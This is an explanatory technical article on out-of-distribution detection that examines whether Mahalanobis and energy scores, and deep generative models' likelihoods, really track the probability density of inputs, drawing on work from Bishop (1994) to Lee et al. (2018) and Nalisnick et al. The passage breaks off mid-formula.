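# Mahalanobis and Energy Scores and the Probability Density of Inputs

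## What a density score is and why low density was expected to reveal unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of telling whether an input to a machine-learning model comes from the distribution that produced the model's training data (in-distribution) or from a different one (out-of-distribution). A neural network returns an answer for any input of the right size, but there is good reason to trust the answer only when the input resembles the training data. A detector therefore computes a number for each input, called a score, and rejects the input if the score is too low. Two widely used scores are the Mahalanobis score, which depends on how far an input lies from the nearest class centre in the network's internal representation, and the energy score, which is calculated from the network's outputs with a short formula. Researchers have defended both by arguing that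 they track how probable an input is under the training distribution. The idea of using low probability to detect OOD inputs is older than either score.

### A house number among photographs

The standard example uses two collections of small colour images. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of ten kinds of thing, including frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographs of house numbers. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) remarks that a human would hardly confuse the two. But images in both collections are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. A classifier trained to sort CIFAR-10 photographs will therefore also process a picture of the number 7 on a door and return one of its ten classes, all of which are wrong. A detector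 is meant to flag the picture before anyone uses the answer.

Inside the classifier, a stack of layers turns the input x into a vector z = φ(x), the features, which is the network's last internal description of the image. The final layer then computes K numbers from z, one per class, each a weighted sum plus an offset: f_k(x) = w_k · z + b_k. These are the logits. The softmax function turns them into class probabilities:

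P(class k | x) = exp(f_k(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + ... + exp(f_K(x))]

The K probabilities always sum to one, so the ten classes share out the whole of the probability even when the right answer is not among them. Bayes' rule shows what gets lost. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, writes the probability of a class as

P(C_k | x) = p(x | C_k) P(C_k) / p(x)

where p(x | C_k) is the density of inputs within class k, P(C_k) is the overall frequency of the class, and p(x) is the sum of the numerators over all classes. Now divide the density of every class at x by a thousand. Numerator and denominator shrink together, and the class probabilities stay exactly where they were. Even a perfect classifier could thus give equally confident answers to a common input and to one a thousand times rarer.

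A cut-off on the largest class probability, which Bishop calls the reject option, sets aside inputs where classes overlap, such as a blurred shape that could be a cat or a dog. This is useful, but it is different from detecting unfamiliar inputs. Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, concluded that a model that learns only to discriminate between classes has no built-in way to detect data unlike its training data, whereas a model of the input density is well suited to this.

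### Density and likelihood

The density p(x) is the probability per unit of volume at a point x. If a small region around x has volume V, a new input drawn from the distribution lands there with probability of about p(x)V. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed one, and its value depends on the coordinates. For example, a brightness spread evenly between 0 and 255 has density 1/255, but recording it on a scale from 0 to 1 changes the density to 1. Rescaling like this multiplies every density by the same factor, but a change of coordinates that stretches some regions more than others can reverse which of two points has the higher density.

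Nobody knows the true density of CIFAR-10 photographs, so researchers fit a model to the training images. The density that the fitted model assigns to a point is the point's likelihood. *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, gives the example of a model fitted to images of cars and trucks. The model should assign high density to the region around the vehicles and low density to an image of a deer, so that a threshold between the two levels separates them. The model can be very simple. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes a detector that roughly estimates local density by counting the training examples within a fixed radius of a new input, and rejects the input if the count is low.

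### Measuring a detector

By the convention used here, a higher score means "more like the training data", and the detector accepts every input whose score reaches the threshold. Suppose it scores 20 unseen CIFAR-10 photographs and 10 SVHN house numbers, with the threshold set so that 19 of the 20 photographs pass:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 19 | 1 | 20 |
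| SVHN house numbers | 4 | 6 | 10 |

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where a positive is an accepted input. Here it is 4 out of 10, or 40%, and lower is better. Setting the threshold requires no OOD data, which is convenient because a user rarely knows in advance which OOD inputs the detector will receive.

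AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores above a random OOD input, so it doesn't depend on a particular threshold. The example has 20 × 10 = 200 pairs of a photograph and a house number. All 19 accepted photographs score above the six rejected house numbers, which makes 114 pairs in the right order. Suppose the rejected photograph outscores four of those six, and the four accepted house numbers are outscored by 16, 14, 12 and 10 photographs. This adds 4 + 52 pairs, so the AUROC is 170/200 = 0.85. A score that ignores the input gets 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rate house numbers as more familiar than photographs. An AUROC of 0.85 can seem good even though, at the chosen threshold, this detector accepts 40% of the house numbers.

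### Bishop's argument of 1994

Researchers usually trace the case for using density this way to Bishop (1994), *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. Companies hesitated to use neural networks in industrial applications because it was hard to show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Bishop identified novel inputs as an important potential source of errors, proposed a quantitative way to assess novelty, and demonstrated it on the problem of monitoring oil flow in pipelines that carry several fluids at once.

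Among N training examples, about N·p(x)·V will fall in a small region of volume V around x. With 50,000 examples, a region that holds a thousandth of the probability will contain about 50 of them, while a region of equal volume that holds a ten-millionth will almost certainly contain none. The training data don't constrain the network in the empty region, so its output there is extrapolation. The user therefore fits a density to the training inputs, sets a threshold, and distrusts the network only where the density falls below it. Nalisnick and colleagues find this one-sided threshold in Bishop's paper and in others from the mid-1990s.

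Much of the method's appeal was that it needs no examples of novel data. *A review of novelty detection* (Pimentel et al., 2014) explains that people typically use novelty detection when they have too little abnormal data to model the abnormal classes explicitly. A critical system, for example, produces many records of normal operation but few of failure.

But a detector cannot do entirely without a view of what novel data look like. According to Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Bishop treated the problem as a choice between two distributions, one for familiar and one for novel inputs, and suggested taking the density of the novel inputs to be constant. In other words, novel inputs are spread evenly over input space. Bayes' rule shows how much work this assumption does. Let q(x) be the density of novel inputs and π the fraction of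 all inputs that are novel. Then

P(novel | x) = π q(x) / [π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)]

If q(x) equals a constant c everywhere, p(x) is the only quantity on the right that varies with the input, and the probability of novelty falls as p(x) rises. Setting a threshold on p(x) is therefore equivalent to setting one on the probability of novelty, which exceeds one half when p(x) < πc / (1 − π).

In a one-dimensional example, inputs range from 0 to 10 and the training data follow a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. A tenth of all inputs are novel, and these are spread evenly over the range, so their density is c = 0.1. The cut-off is then 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.011, and the bell curve drops below it about 2.7 standard deviations from the mean. If the novel inputs occupy only the middle half of the range, c doubles and the boundary moves in to about 2.4 standard deviations. If they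 instead cluster in particular places, their density q(x) varies, and the quantity to threshold is the ratio of the two densities rather than p(x) alone.

Smyth had developed much the same method a year before Bishop, for the ground antennas that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to track spacecraft. A small neural network used twelve features of the sensor signals to distinguish an antenna's normal state from three known faults. Smyth added an "unknown" state with a flat density over a bounded range of feature values, and fitted a mixture of ten bell curves to the data from the known states. In a test at Goldstone, California, the system assigned a stretch of about two minutes to the unknown state. This looked like a false alarm until a later inspection of the raw signals found large transients of unknown origin. The classifier without the density model also detected a problem, but labelled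 it as one of the known faults. When Smyth left known faults out of the network's training and then tested the system on them, it classed them as unknown in every case.

That is evidence for the argument, though on a small problem. Smyth's density model covered only two of the twelve features, the two judged most sensitive to changes in the system, because density models work poorly in many dimensions. He was also uneasy about the flat density, and called the choice of a density for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed". He thought the obvious alternative, a threshold placed directly on the density of known data, was no better founded, since someone still has to choose the threshold.

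Later theory kept this assumption and stated it more precisely. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, start from the description that "anomalies are not concentrated" and derive the task of finding level sets of the data density, the regions where the density exceeds a given value. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, treat a "concentration assumption" as a fundamental principle of the field. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) explains that this means many classic detectors implicitly assume a uniform distribution for anomalies, even though none appears in their formulas.

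A flat density may be a fair way to express ignorance about a pair of antenna features, but it is much less plausible for images. An image drawn evenly from all possible settings of 3,072 colour values looks like television static and almost never like a house number. House numbers occupy a tiny, highly structured part of the space, and the flat density doesn't indicate whether photographs are dense or sparse there.

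### How closely a score must follow density

Statements that a score is "tied to density" can mean three things of very different strength.

The strictest is equality up to a constant, s(x) = log p(x) + c, with the same c for every input. The difference between two scores, s(x) − s(y), is then exactly the logarithm of p(x)/p(y). The constant is often unknown. If a model defines its density as exp(s(x))/Z, where the normalizing constant Z is the integral of exp(s(x)) over all inputs, then c = log Z, and Z may be impossible to compute in practice.

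A looser tie is the same ranking. The score may be any strictly increasing function of the density, so that whenever one input has a higher density than another it also has a higher score. The loosest is correlation, where scores tend to rise with density but some pairs come out in the wrong order. Four made-up inputs show the difference:

| Input | Log density | Equal up to a constant | Same ranking | Merely correlated |
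|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 9 | 0.37 | 9 |
| B | −2 | 8 | 0.14 | 5 |
| C | −4 | 6 | 0.02 | 2 |
| D | −8 | 2 | 0.0003 | 3 |

A threshold detector needs only a score that ranks inputs in the same order as their density. *Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) describes the standard approach as estimating the region where the density exceeds some level α and declaring everything outside it novel. If s(x) = g(p(x)) with g strictly increasing, the inputs with p(x) > α are those with s(x) > g(α), so thresholding s at g(α) gives the same decisions as thresholding p at α. AUROC and FPR95 are also the same, since both depend only on the order of the scores. An unnormalized density can therefore serve as a detector even when the normalizing constant Z is unknown.

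Correlation does not guarantee this. In the table, the correlation between the last column and the log density is about 0.7, which would count as strong in many fields, yet a detector that rejects the lowest-scoring input rejects C and keeps D, the least probable of the four. The ranking must also hold for the inputs the detector is meant to catch, because a score could order CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly by density and still place images of house numbers anywhere in the ranking.

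### Four steps from a score to a verdict

To conclude from a low Mahalanobis or energy score that an input is OOD *because it is improbable*, someone has to take four steps:

1. **From the score to a model's density.** The score must rank inputs as the density of some definite model does, and this fails if the formula leaves out a term that differs between inputs or if no properly normalized model corresponds to it.
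2. **From the model's density to the true density of the features.** The model must describe how the features really are distributed, and this fails if it assumes the wrong shape, most easily in the sparse regions where there are few training examples to check it against.
3. **From the density of features to the density of inputs.** Low density at z must mean low density at x, and this fails if the network maps very different images to the same features or stretches some parts of input space more than others.
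4. **From low input density to "OOD".** OOD inputs must lie where the training density is low, and this fails if another distribution places its inputs where the training density is high.

Bishop's assumption belongs to step 4. He starts with a density over the inputs, so he does not need steps 1 to 3, which arise only because the modern scores are computed from a classifier's last layers. The claim that a score directly gives the density of inputs depends on all three of those steps, and can be wrong for any of the reasons listed under them.

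If steps 1 to 3 each preserve the ranking, the score ranks inputs by their true density. Correlation at each step does not guarantee this, because A can correlate with B at 0.7, and B with C at 0.7, while A and C have zero correlation. A score may therefore be unrelated to the density of the inputs even when two links, tested separately, each show a fairly strong correlation.

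## 2018: The Mahalanobis score and its Gaussian assumption

Smyth had kept to two features because density models work poorly in many dimensions. A trained image classifier offers a way around this problem because it reduces an image to a few hundred features in which the classes lie far apart. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) built the Mahalanobis score on this idea in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They say they aim to measure the probability density of a test input in the network's feature space, and they model that density with one Gaussian per class, a bell curve in as many dimensions as there are features. The method works on any trained softmax classifier without retraining. They expect a Gaussian shape because the classifier uses a softmax.

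### From Gaussian classes to a softmax

Suppose the features z of class k follow a Gaussian with mean μ_k and covariance matrix S, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair of features varies together. Every class has its own mean, but all share the same S. With m features, the density within class k is

p(z | k) = exp(−½ d_k²) / √((2π)^m det S), where d_k² = (z − μ_k)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

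The quantity d_k² is the squared Mahalanobis distance from z to the class mean. It equals the ordinary squared distance after rescaling the space so that the class spreads equally in every direction. The determinant det S measures how large a volume the Gaussian covers.

In Bayes' rule, the numerator for class k is P(k) p(z | k). With the square multiplied out, its logarithm is

log P(k) + log p(z | k) = −½ zᵀS⁻¹z + μ_kᵀS⁻¹z − ½ μ_kᵀS⁻¹μ_k + log P(k) + constant

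The first term on the right does not depend on k. It occurs in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels, and so does the constant. This leaves a softmax with logits w_k · z + b_k, where

w_k = S⁻¹μ_k and b_k = −½ μ_kᵀS⁻¹μ_k + log P(k)

Statisticians call this model linear discriminant analysis. The quadratic term cancels only if all classes share a covariance matrix. If each class had its own matrix S_k, the term −½ zᵀS_k⁻¹z would differ between classes, and the logits would contain squares and products of features, which the last layer of an ordinary classifier does not compute.

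Lee and colleagues then reason in the opposite direction, from the softmax back to the Gaussian distribution. The last layer of a trained network is a softmax with linear logits. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to the same form, so they suggest that the network's features "might also follow" that distribution.

### Why the inference fails in reverse

The "might" is necessary because many other distributions lead to the same softmax. The lecture notes for Stanford's machine-learning course CS229 state that the converse is false and mention Poisson data as a counterexample. If a single feature z has a Poisson distribution with mean 2 in one class and 6 in the other, and the classes are equally common, the log-odds of the second class are z log 3 − 4, which is linear in z. Yet z is not Gaussian, since it takes only whole, non-negative values.

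There is a general recipe for such counterexamples. Start from the Gaussian classes and multiply the density of every class by the same non-negative function h(z). The results must still integrate to one, so divide each by A_k, the integral of h(z) p(z | k), and change the class frequencies from P(k) to a multiple of A_k P(k). In Bayes' rule the A_k cancel within each class and h(z) cancels between numerator and denominator:

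A_k P(k) · h(z) p(z | k) / A_k = h(z) · P(k) p(z | k)

The class probabilities are therefore unchanged at every z, while the overall density of the features changes from p(z) to a constant multiple of h(z) p(z). If the class frequencies must stay fixed, the offset b_k becomes b_k − log A_k and the logits remain linear.

For example, suppose one feature has means −2 and 2 in two equally common classes, with variance 1. The log-odds are 4z. Let h(z) be 100 wherever z is more than 5 from zero, and 1 elsewhere. By symmetry, A_k is the same for both classes (about 1.13), so neither the class frequencies nor the log-odds change. But the share of inputs more than 5 from zero rises from 0.13% to 12%. Before the change, the density at z = 4.9 is 1.8 times the density at z = 5.1. Afterwards, the density at 5.1 is 55 times the density at 4.9. The two densities therefore give the same softmax but rank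 these points in opposite orders.

Banerjee, in *An Analysis of Logistic Models*, worked out exactly how much freedom there is. The log-odds between classes are linear in z, apart from an offset, if and only if all the class densities have the form

p(z | k) = exp(θ_k · z − ψ(θ_k)) p₀(z)

where θ_k is a vector for each class, ψ(θ_k) makes the density integrate to one, and p₀ can be any non-negative function with a finite integral, as long as all classes share it. In the Gaussian case θ_k is S⁻¹μ_k, and p₀(z) is proportional to exp(−½ zᵀS⁻¹z), the term that cancelled in the derivation. A softmax can tell us about the θ_k but nothing about p₀. That is a serious gap for a density score, since p₀ largely determines how fast the density falls away from the training data.

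Even if the features of each class are Gaussian, the softmax does not determine their density. In their supplement, Lee and colleagues give the conditions under which a Gaussian model matches a given last layer. The main condition is μ_k = S w_k, where μ_k is the mean of class k, S is the covariance, and w_k is the last layer's weight vector for that class. For any valid S, we can compute the means from this equation and adjust the class frequencies to give the right offsets. Every choice of S therefore produces the same class probabilities but a different density.

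Training may still push features towards a Gaussian shape for some other reason. The softmax derivation does not show that it does, so the evidence has to come from the features themselves.

### Fitting the Gaussians and computing the score

Fitting the model takes one pass over the training data. With N training examples, N_k of them in class k, the estimates are

μ̂_k = (1/N_k) Σ z_i, summed over the examples of class k

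Ŝ = (1/N) Σ (z_i − μ̂_(y_i)) (z_i − μ̂_(y_i))ᵀ, summed over all examples, where y_i is the class of example i

The method averages the features of each class, subtracts from each example the average of its class, and computes a single covariance matrix from the differences. The class averages and the covariance matrix are the maximum-likelihood estimates, the values that give the training features the highest density.

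Pooling the classes also helps when each class has few examples. The features in Lee and colleagues' incremental-learning experiments have 512 dimensions, and CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes, has only 500 training images per class. A covariance matrix estimated from 500 examples in 512 dimensions has no inverse, so the distance would be undefined if each class had its own matrix.

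The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

s(x) = −min_k d_k²

Lee and colleagues say that this corresponds to the log of the probability density. Taking the logarithm of the Gaussian formula shows in what sense:

log p(z | k) = −½ d_k² − ½ log det S − (m/2) log 2π = −½ d_k² + constant

The score is therefore twice the log density of the nearest class, up to a constant. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) keeps the factor of one half in its score, which does not change the ranking. Morteza and Li (2021) point out in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* that the density of the features as a whole is a sum over all classes, so it is not quite the same as the density of the nearest class.

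The covariance matters because features vary more in some directions than in others. Take a class with mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.25), so that the first feature has standard deviation 2 and the second 0.5:

| Point | Ordinary distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | −½ d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 16 / 4 = 4 | −2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 / 0.25 = 16 | −8 |

The point (0, 2) is closer to the mean than (4, 0) in Euclidean distance, but it is four standard deviations from the mean, while (4, 0) is only two. Its log density is 6 nats (units of the natural logarithm) lower, so its probability density is about 400 times lower.

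The constant is the same for every input only because all classes share S. With separate covariances, the term −½ log det S_k depends on which class is nearest. Suppose class A has variance 1 in each of two directions and class B has variance 100 in each. One input has a squared distance of 4 from A, and another has a squared distance of 1 from B. Half the log-determinant is 0 for A and 4.6 for B, so the log densities are −2 and −5.1, leaving out the shared 2π term. Distance alone would rank the second input as more familiar, but its density is about 22 times lower because class B spreads its probability over a much larger area.

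In high dimensions, a small difference in spread between classes can change the log-determinant substantially. If one class has standard deviations 10% larger than another's in all 512 directions, half the log-determinant differs by 512 × log 1.1, or about 49 nats. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) switched to separate covariances after finding that the shared one did not fit even the final layers of a very simple network. With separate covariances, a score that drops the log-determinant no longer ranks inputs by density.

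### Classifying by the nearest mean

Lee and colleagues' main evidence for the Gaussian assumption is that the fitted model classifies well. They discarded the softmax layer and assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance. They did this with a 100-layer DenseNet and a 34-layer ResNet, two standard designs for image classification. They also tried two ready-made ResNets on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and there they added a term for class frequency.

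| Network | Data | Accuracy, softmax | Accuracy, nearest mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.16% | 94.76% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | 77.64% | 74.01% |
| DenseNet | SVHN | 96.42% | 96.32% |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-10 | 93.61% | 94.13% |
| ResNet, 34 layers | CIFAR-100 | 78.08% | 77.86% |
| ResNet, 34 layers | SVHN | 96.62% | 96.58% |
| ResNet, 101 layers | ImageNet | 75.66% | 73.49% |
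| ResNet, 18 layers | ImageNet | 68.69% | 63.32% |

On the small images the two methods perform nearly equally well, except for DenseNet on CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues found this striking, because a classifier built from class densities usually does much worse than a softmax when both are trained from scratch. They also noted that the gap on ImageNet is smaller for the network with the higher training accuracy. They drew a two-dimensional map of the CIFAR-10 features, in which the ten classes form clearly separate clusters.

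Some papers overstate how well this result supports the Gaussian assumption. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the accuracy as a result that "supports the assumptions", and Morteza and Li write that Lee and colleagues had empirically validated the Gaussian assumption. Accuracy depends on which mean is nearest to each test image, and that can be the same for almost every image even when the classes have very different shapes.

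For example, suppose two classes on a line have means −3 and 3, each with variance 1, and each point is assigned to the class with the nearest mean. The accuracy is 99.9% if the classes are Gaussian, 99.3% if they follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and 100% if they are uniform. At z = 9, six standard deviations beyond the right-hand mean, the Laplace density is about 24,000 times the Gaussian one, and the uniform density is zero. So even when accuracies differ by less than one percentage point, the densities can differ enormously at the kind of point a detector is meant to judge. The map of the features doesn't establish the density either, because clusters of any shape can be far apart.

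One reviewer for NIPS 2018, which published the paper, objected that it was still unclear whether the Gaussian assumption was reasonable. Later measurements were mixed. For example, *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found tails much heavier than a Gaussian's in some networks and a roughly Gaussian pattern in another.

A detector needs only the ranking, though, and the score can still rank inputs correctly when the features aren't Gaussian. Suppose the density of each class is g(d_k²) for some decreasing function g that all classes share. The nearest class then has density g(min_k d_k²), and the score ranks inputs correctly by that density, however heavy the tails. This requires points of equal density to lie on ellipsoids described by S, and the density to fall off in the same way in every class. Accuracy doesn't test these conditions either, but they are weaker than requiring Gaussian features.

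### The detection experiments

For the main detection experiments, Lee and colleagues trained both networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They tested each of the six trained networks on three other datasets as OOD data. For the CIFAR networks, these were SVHN, TinyImageNet (photographs from ImageNet) and LSUN (photographs of scenes), the last two reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. For the SVHN networks, CIFAR-10 replaced SVHN. They compared the Mahalanobis score with the largest softmax probability and with ODIN, a detector that flattens the softmax by dividing the logits by a constant and also modifies the input slightly.

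The full method had a higher AUROC than ODIN in all 18 combinations, with values from 0.972 to 0.999. With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and LSUN as OOD data, FPR95 fell from 54.4% for ODIN to 9.1%. But the full method is more than the Mahalanobis score. It has two additions, and Lee and colleagues measured their effect separately for one combination, the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SVHN as OOD data:

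| Method | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 67.53% | 0.8988 |
| ODIN | 13.45% | 0.9665 |
| Mahalanobis score, last layer only | 45.49% | 0.9392 |
| with input perturbation | 7.74% | 0.9830 |
| with several layers combined | 8.55% | 0.9837 |
| with both | 3.58% | 0.9914 |

The plain score beats the largest softmax probability, but it accepts almost half of the house numbers, and ODIN does far better than either. Either addition alone brings FPR95 below 9%. A second NIPS reviewer wondered whether the results came from the Mahalanobis distance, the features, the combination of layers or the method of learning the weights. The table partly answers this by showing that, at least in this case, most of the improvement over the softmax comes from the additions.

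**Input perturbation.** Before scoring an image, the method shifts every colour value by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score:

x̂ = x + ε · sign(∇s(x))

The detector then uses s(x̂), which for small ε is approximately s(x) plus ε times the sum of the absolute slopes of the score with respect to the colour values. Two images with the same feature density can therefore get different scores. If both start at −100 and their absolute slopes add up to 1,000 and 5,000, a shift of ε = 0.002 raises them to about −98 and −90. Lee and colleagues say that the perturbation can separate familiar images from OOD ones more strongly, which suggests that the slope carries useful information. But the density at the original image does not determine the slope, which describes how the score changes around that image.

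The second addition computes a Mahalanobis score s_l(x) at the end of each block of layers, with separate means and a separate covariance for each block, and sums the scores with weights α_l. Lee and colleagues found that in their DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, earlier layers often detected OOD images better than the last layer did, for instance with LSUN and TinyImageNet. The argument from the softmax doesn't explain this, because it applies only to the features that feed directly into the final layer. The reviewer who had doubted the Gaussian assumption made a similar point, saying that intuitively, features wouldn't be Gaussian except very deep in the network.

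The weights make the score even less like a density. Lee and colleagues fitted them by logistic regression on validation images labelled as in-distribution or OOD, so the weighted sum estimates the log-odds that an image is in-distribution rather than from that OOD collection. Even if every s_l were a perfect log density, the sum would still be a classifier for two known groups of images.

In the main results, the validation set contained 1,000 images for each pair of collections, and its OOD images came from the same collection as those in the test. Lee and colleagues used it to choose both ε and the weights. ODIN had the same advantage, so the comparison is fair, but neither result shows how well a detector works on OOD data that nobody anticipated. The reviewer remarked that if one knows what the OOD data look like, the task becomes ordinary binary classification.

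Lee and colleagues recognized the problem and repeated the experiments without OOD images. In their place they used adversarial examples, which are in-distribution images with small changes calculated to make the network give a wrong answer. They produced them with the fast gradient sign method, which moves each colour value by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the network's error. The change of tuning data made little difference in some cases and a great deal in others:

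| Network and training data | OOD data | FPR95, tuned on OOD images | FPR95, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 9.2% | 10.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 17.5% | 37.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.6% | 24.2% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 9.1% | 29.7% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 9.1% | 43.4% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 8.1% | 58.1% |

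The method still had a higher AUROC than both ODIN and the largest softmax probability in every combination, so the results do not depend entirely on seeing the OOD data in advance. Lee and colleagues claim that tuning without OOD data maintains performance, but this holds only for some of the networks. Within each row of the table, the network, its features and the fitted Gaussians are the same, so the density of the features cannot explain any difference in the results. Only ε and the layer weights can differ, and for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 they change the share of accepted house numbers from 8% to 58%.

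Later figures for the Mahalanobis score are more modest than the headline results of 2018. Morteza and Li list an average FPR95 over six OOD collections of 37.0% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 57.0% for one trained on CIFAR-100. The largest softmax probability did worse, at 51.0% and 80.4%, so the Mahalanobis score was useful but far from perfect. These figures are not directly comparable with those of 2018, because the network and most of the OOD collections differ.

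An experiment in Lee and colleagues' supplement comes closer to testing density. Using the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they searched for images whose features lie as close as possible to the mean of a chosen class, which maximizes the fitted density of that class. The search produced images that look like random noise, and the network assigned them to the chosen class. In the last layer's features alone, a noise image can therefore be closer to a class mean than a photograph is. The full detector still separated the noise images from real photographs better than the other methods did, and Lee and colleagues found the input perturbation very useful for this.

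## 2018 onwards: Generative models that gave unfamiliar images higher likelihood

Lee and colleagues fitted a density to a classifier's features. A deep generative model, a neural network that learns how the data are distributed, can instead fit a density to the inputs, as Bishop originally proposed. That leaves only two of the four steps open: whether the model's density matches the true density, and whether OOD images have low true density.

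In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained models on the photographs in CIFAR-10 and found that the models gave higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN than to the photographs. Researchers have since proposed several causes. They disagree mainly about whether the models estimate density wrongly or house numbers really do lie where the density of photographs is high.

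### How three kinds of model arrive at a likelihood

A normalizing flow is an invertible function f that turns an image x into a vector z = f(x) with equally many numbers. Training adjusts f until the vectors look like draws from a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of the image is then

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the Gaussian log density of z. The second, the volume term, measures how much f stretches space around x. If f doubles distances in one dimension, an interval around x maps to an interval twice as long around z, which contains twice the probability, so the density at x is twice the density at z. Glow, the flow in most of these experiments, uses coupling layers. Each layer copies half of its input unchanged, then scales and shifts the other half by amounts that a neural network computes from the copied half. The layer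 is easy to invert, and its volume term is the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors.

An autoregressive model, such as PixelCNN, puts the colour values in a fixed order and predicts each one from those before it. The likelihood is the product of the predictions:

log p(x) = Σ_i log p(x_i | x_1, ..., x_(i−1))

This is exact too. (PixelCNN predicts one of 256 brightness levels, so strictly speaking it gives a probability and not a density.)

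A variational autoencoder (VAE) assumes that each image comes from a short hidden code z, drawn from a prior p(z), which a decoder network turns into a distribution over images p(x | z). The likelihood is an average over all possible codes and is too expensive to compute. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution q(z | x) of plausible codes for the image, which gives a lower bound:

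log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the proposed codes reproduce the image. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalizes proposals that differ from the prior.

Papers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, −log₂ p(x) / D, where D is the number of colour values in the image and each value runs from 0 to 255. This is roughly the number of bits per colour value that a compression program based on the model would use, so fewer bits mean higher likelihood. An uncompressed value takes 8 bits.

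### House numbers outscore photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on CIFAR-10 and another on FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For the second model, the unfamiliar images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in the same format. They also tried constant images (mid-grey for the first model, black for the second) and random noise. The average bits per dimension were:

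| Images scored | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.386 | 2.902 |
| New images from the same collection | 3.464 | 2.958 |
| Unfamiliar collection (SVHN or MNIST) | 2.389 | 1.833 |
| Constant image | 0.589 | 0.339 |
| Random noise | 15.773 | 8.686 |

The gap in average log-likelihood between house numbers and new photographs is 1.075 bits per colour value, or about 3,300 bits over all 3,072 values. The model's density at an average house number is therefore about 2³³⁰⁰ times its density at an average photograph. Histograms show the whole SVHN collection shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few extreme images do not explain the gap. A detector that rejects images with low likelihood would do far worse than chance.

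The last row shows that the method does work for one kind of novelty, random noise. Encoding the noise takes almost 16 bits per value, about twice as many as storing it uncompressed, so a threshold would catch it easily. Bishop's flat density describes this kind of input.

The effect is asymmetric. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihood than house numbers, as one would hope, and a model trained on MNIST gives clothing lower likelihood than digits. Other pairs of datasets also show the effect in one direction. Glow trained on CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) gives SVHN images higher likelihood than faces. Trained on ImageNet, it gives higher likelihood to SVHN by a wide margin and to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by a modest one.

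PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same effect as Glow on both main pairs of datasets. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have prevented it. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed it.

### Smaller variance, higher likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues examined the two terms of the flow's formula separately. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for house numbers than for photographs, as expected, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed it. To test whether the volume term was responsible, they trained a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers shift values without scaling them, so that the volume term is the same for every image. House numbers still got higher likelihood than photographs.

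The constant-volume model is simple enough to analyse. Let p be the distribution of the training images and q that of the unfamiliar ones, with covariance matrices Σ_p and Σ_q, and assume that both have the same mean image x₀. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the model's log density at x₀. A second-order expansion around x₀, averaged over each collection, gives

E_q[log p_θ(x)] − E_p[log p_θ(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_q − Σ_p)]

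where p_θ is the model's density and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first-order terms cancel because the means agree. If the log density curves downwards, as it does at the top of a hill, the diagonal entries of H are negative and the collection with less variance has the higher average likelihood. For a constant-volume Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, with the covariances taken to be diagonal, the right-hand side becomes

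(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

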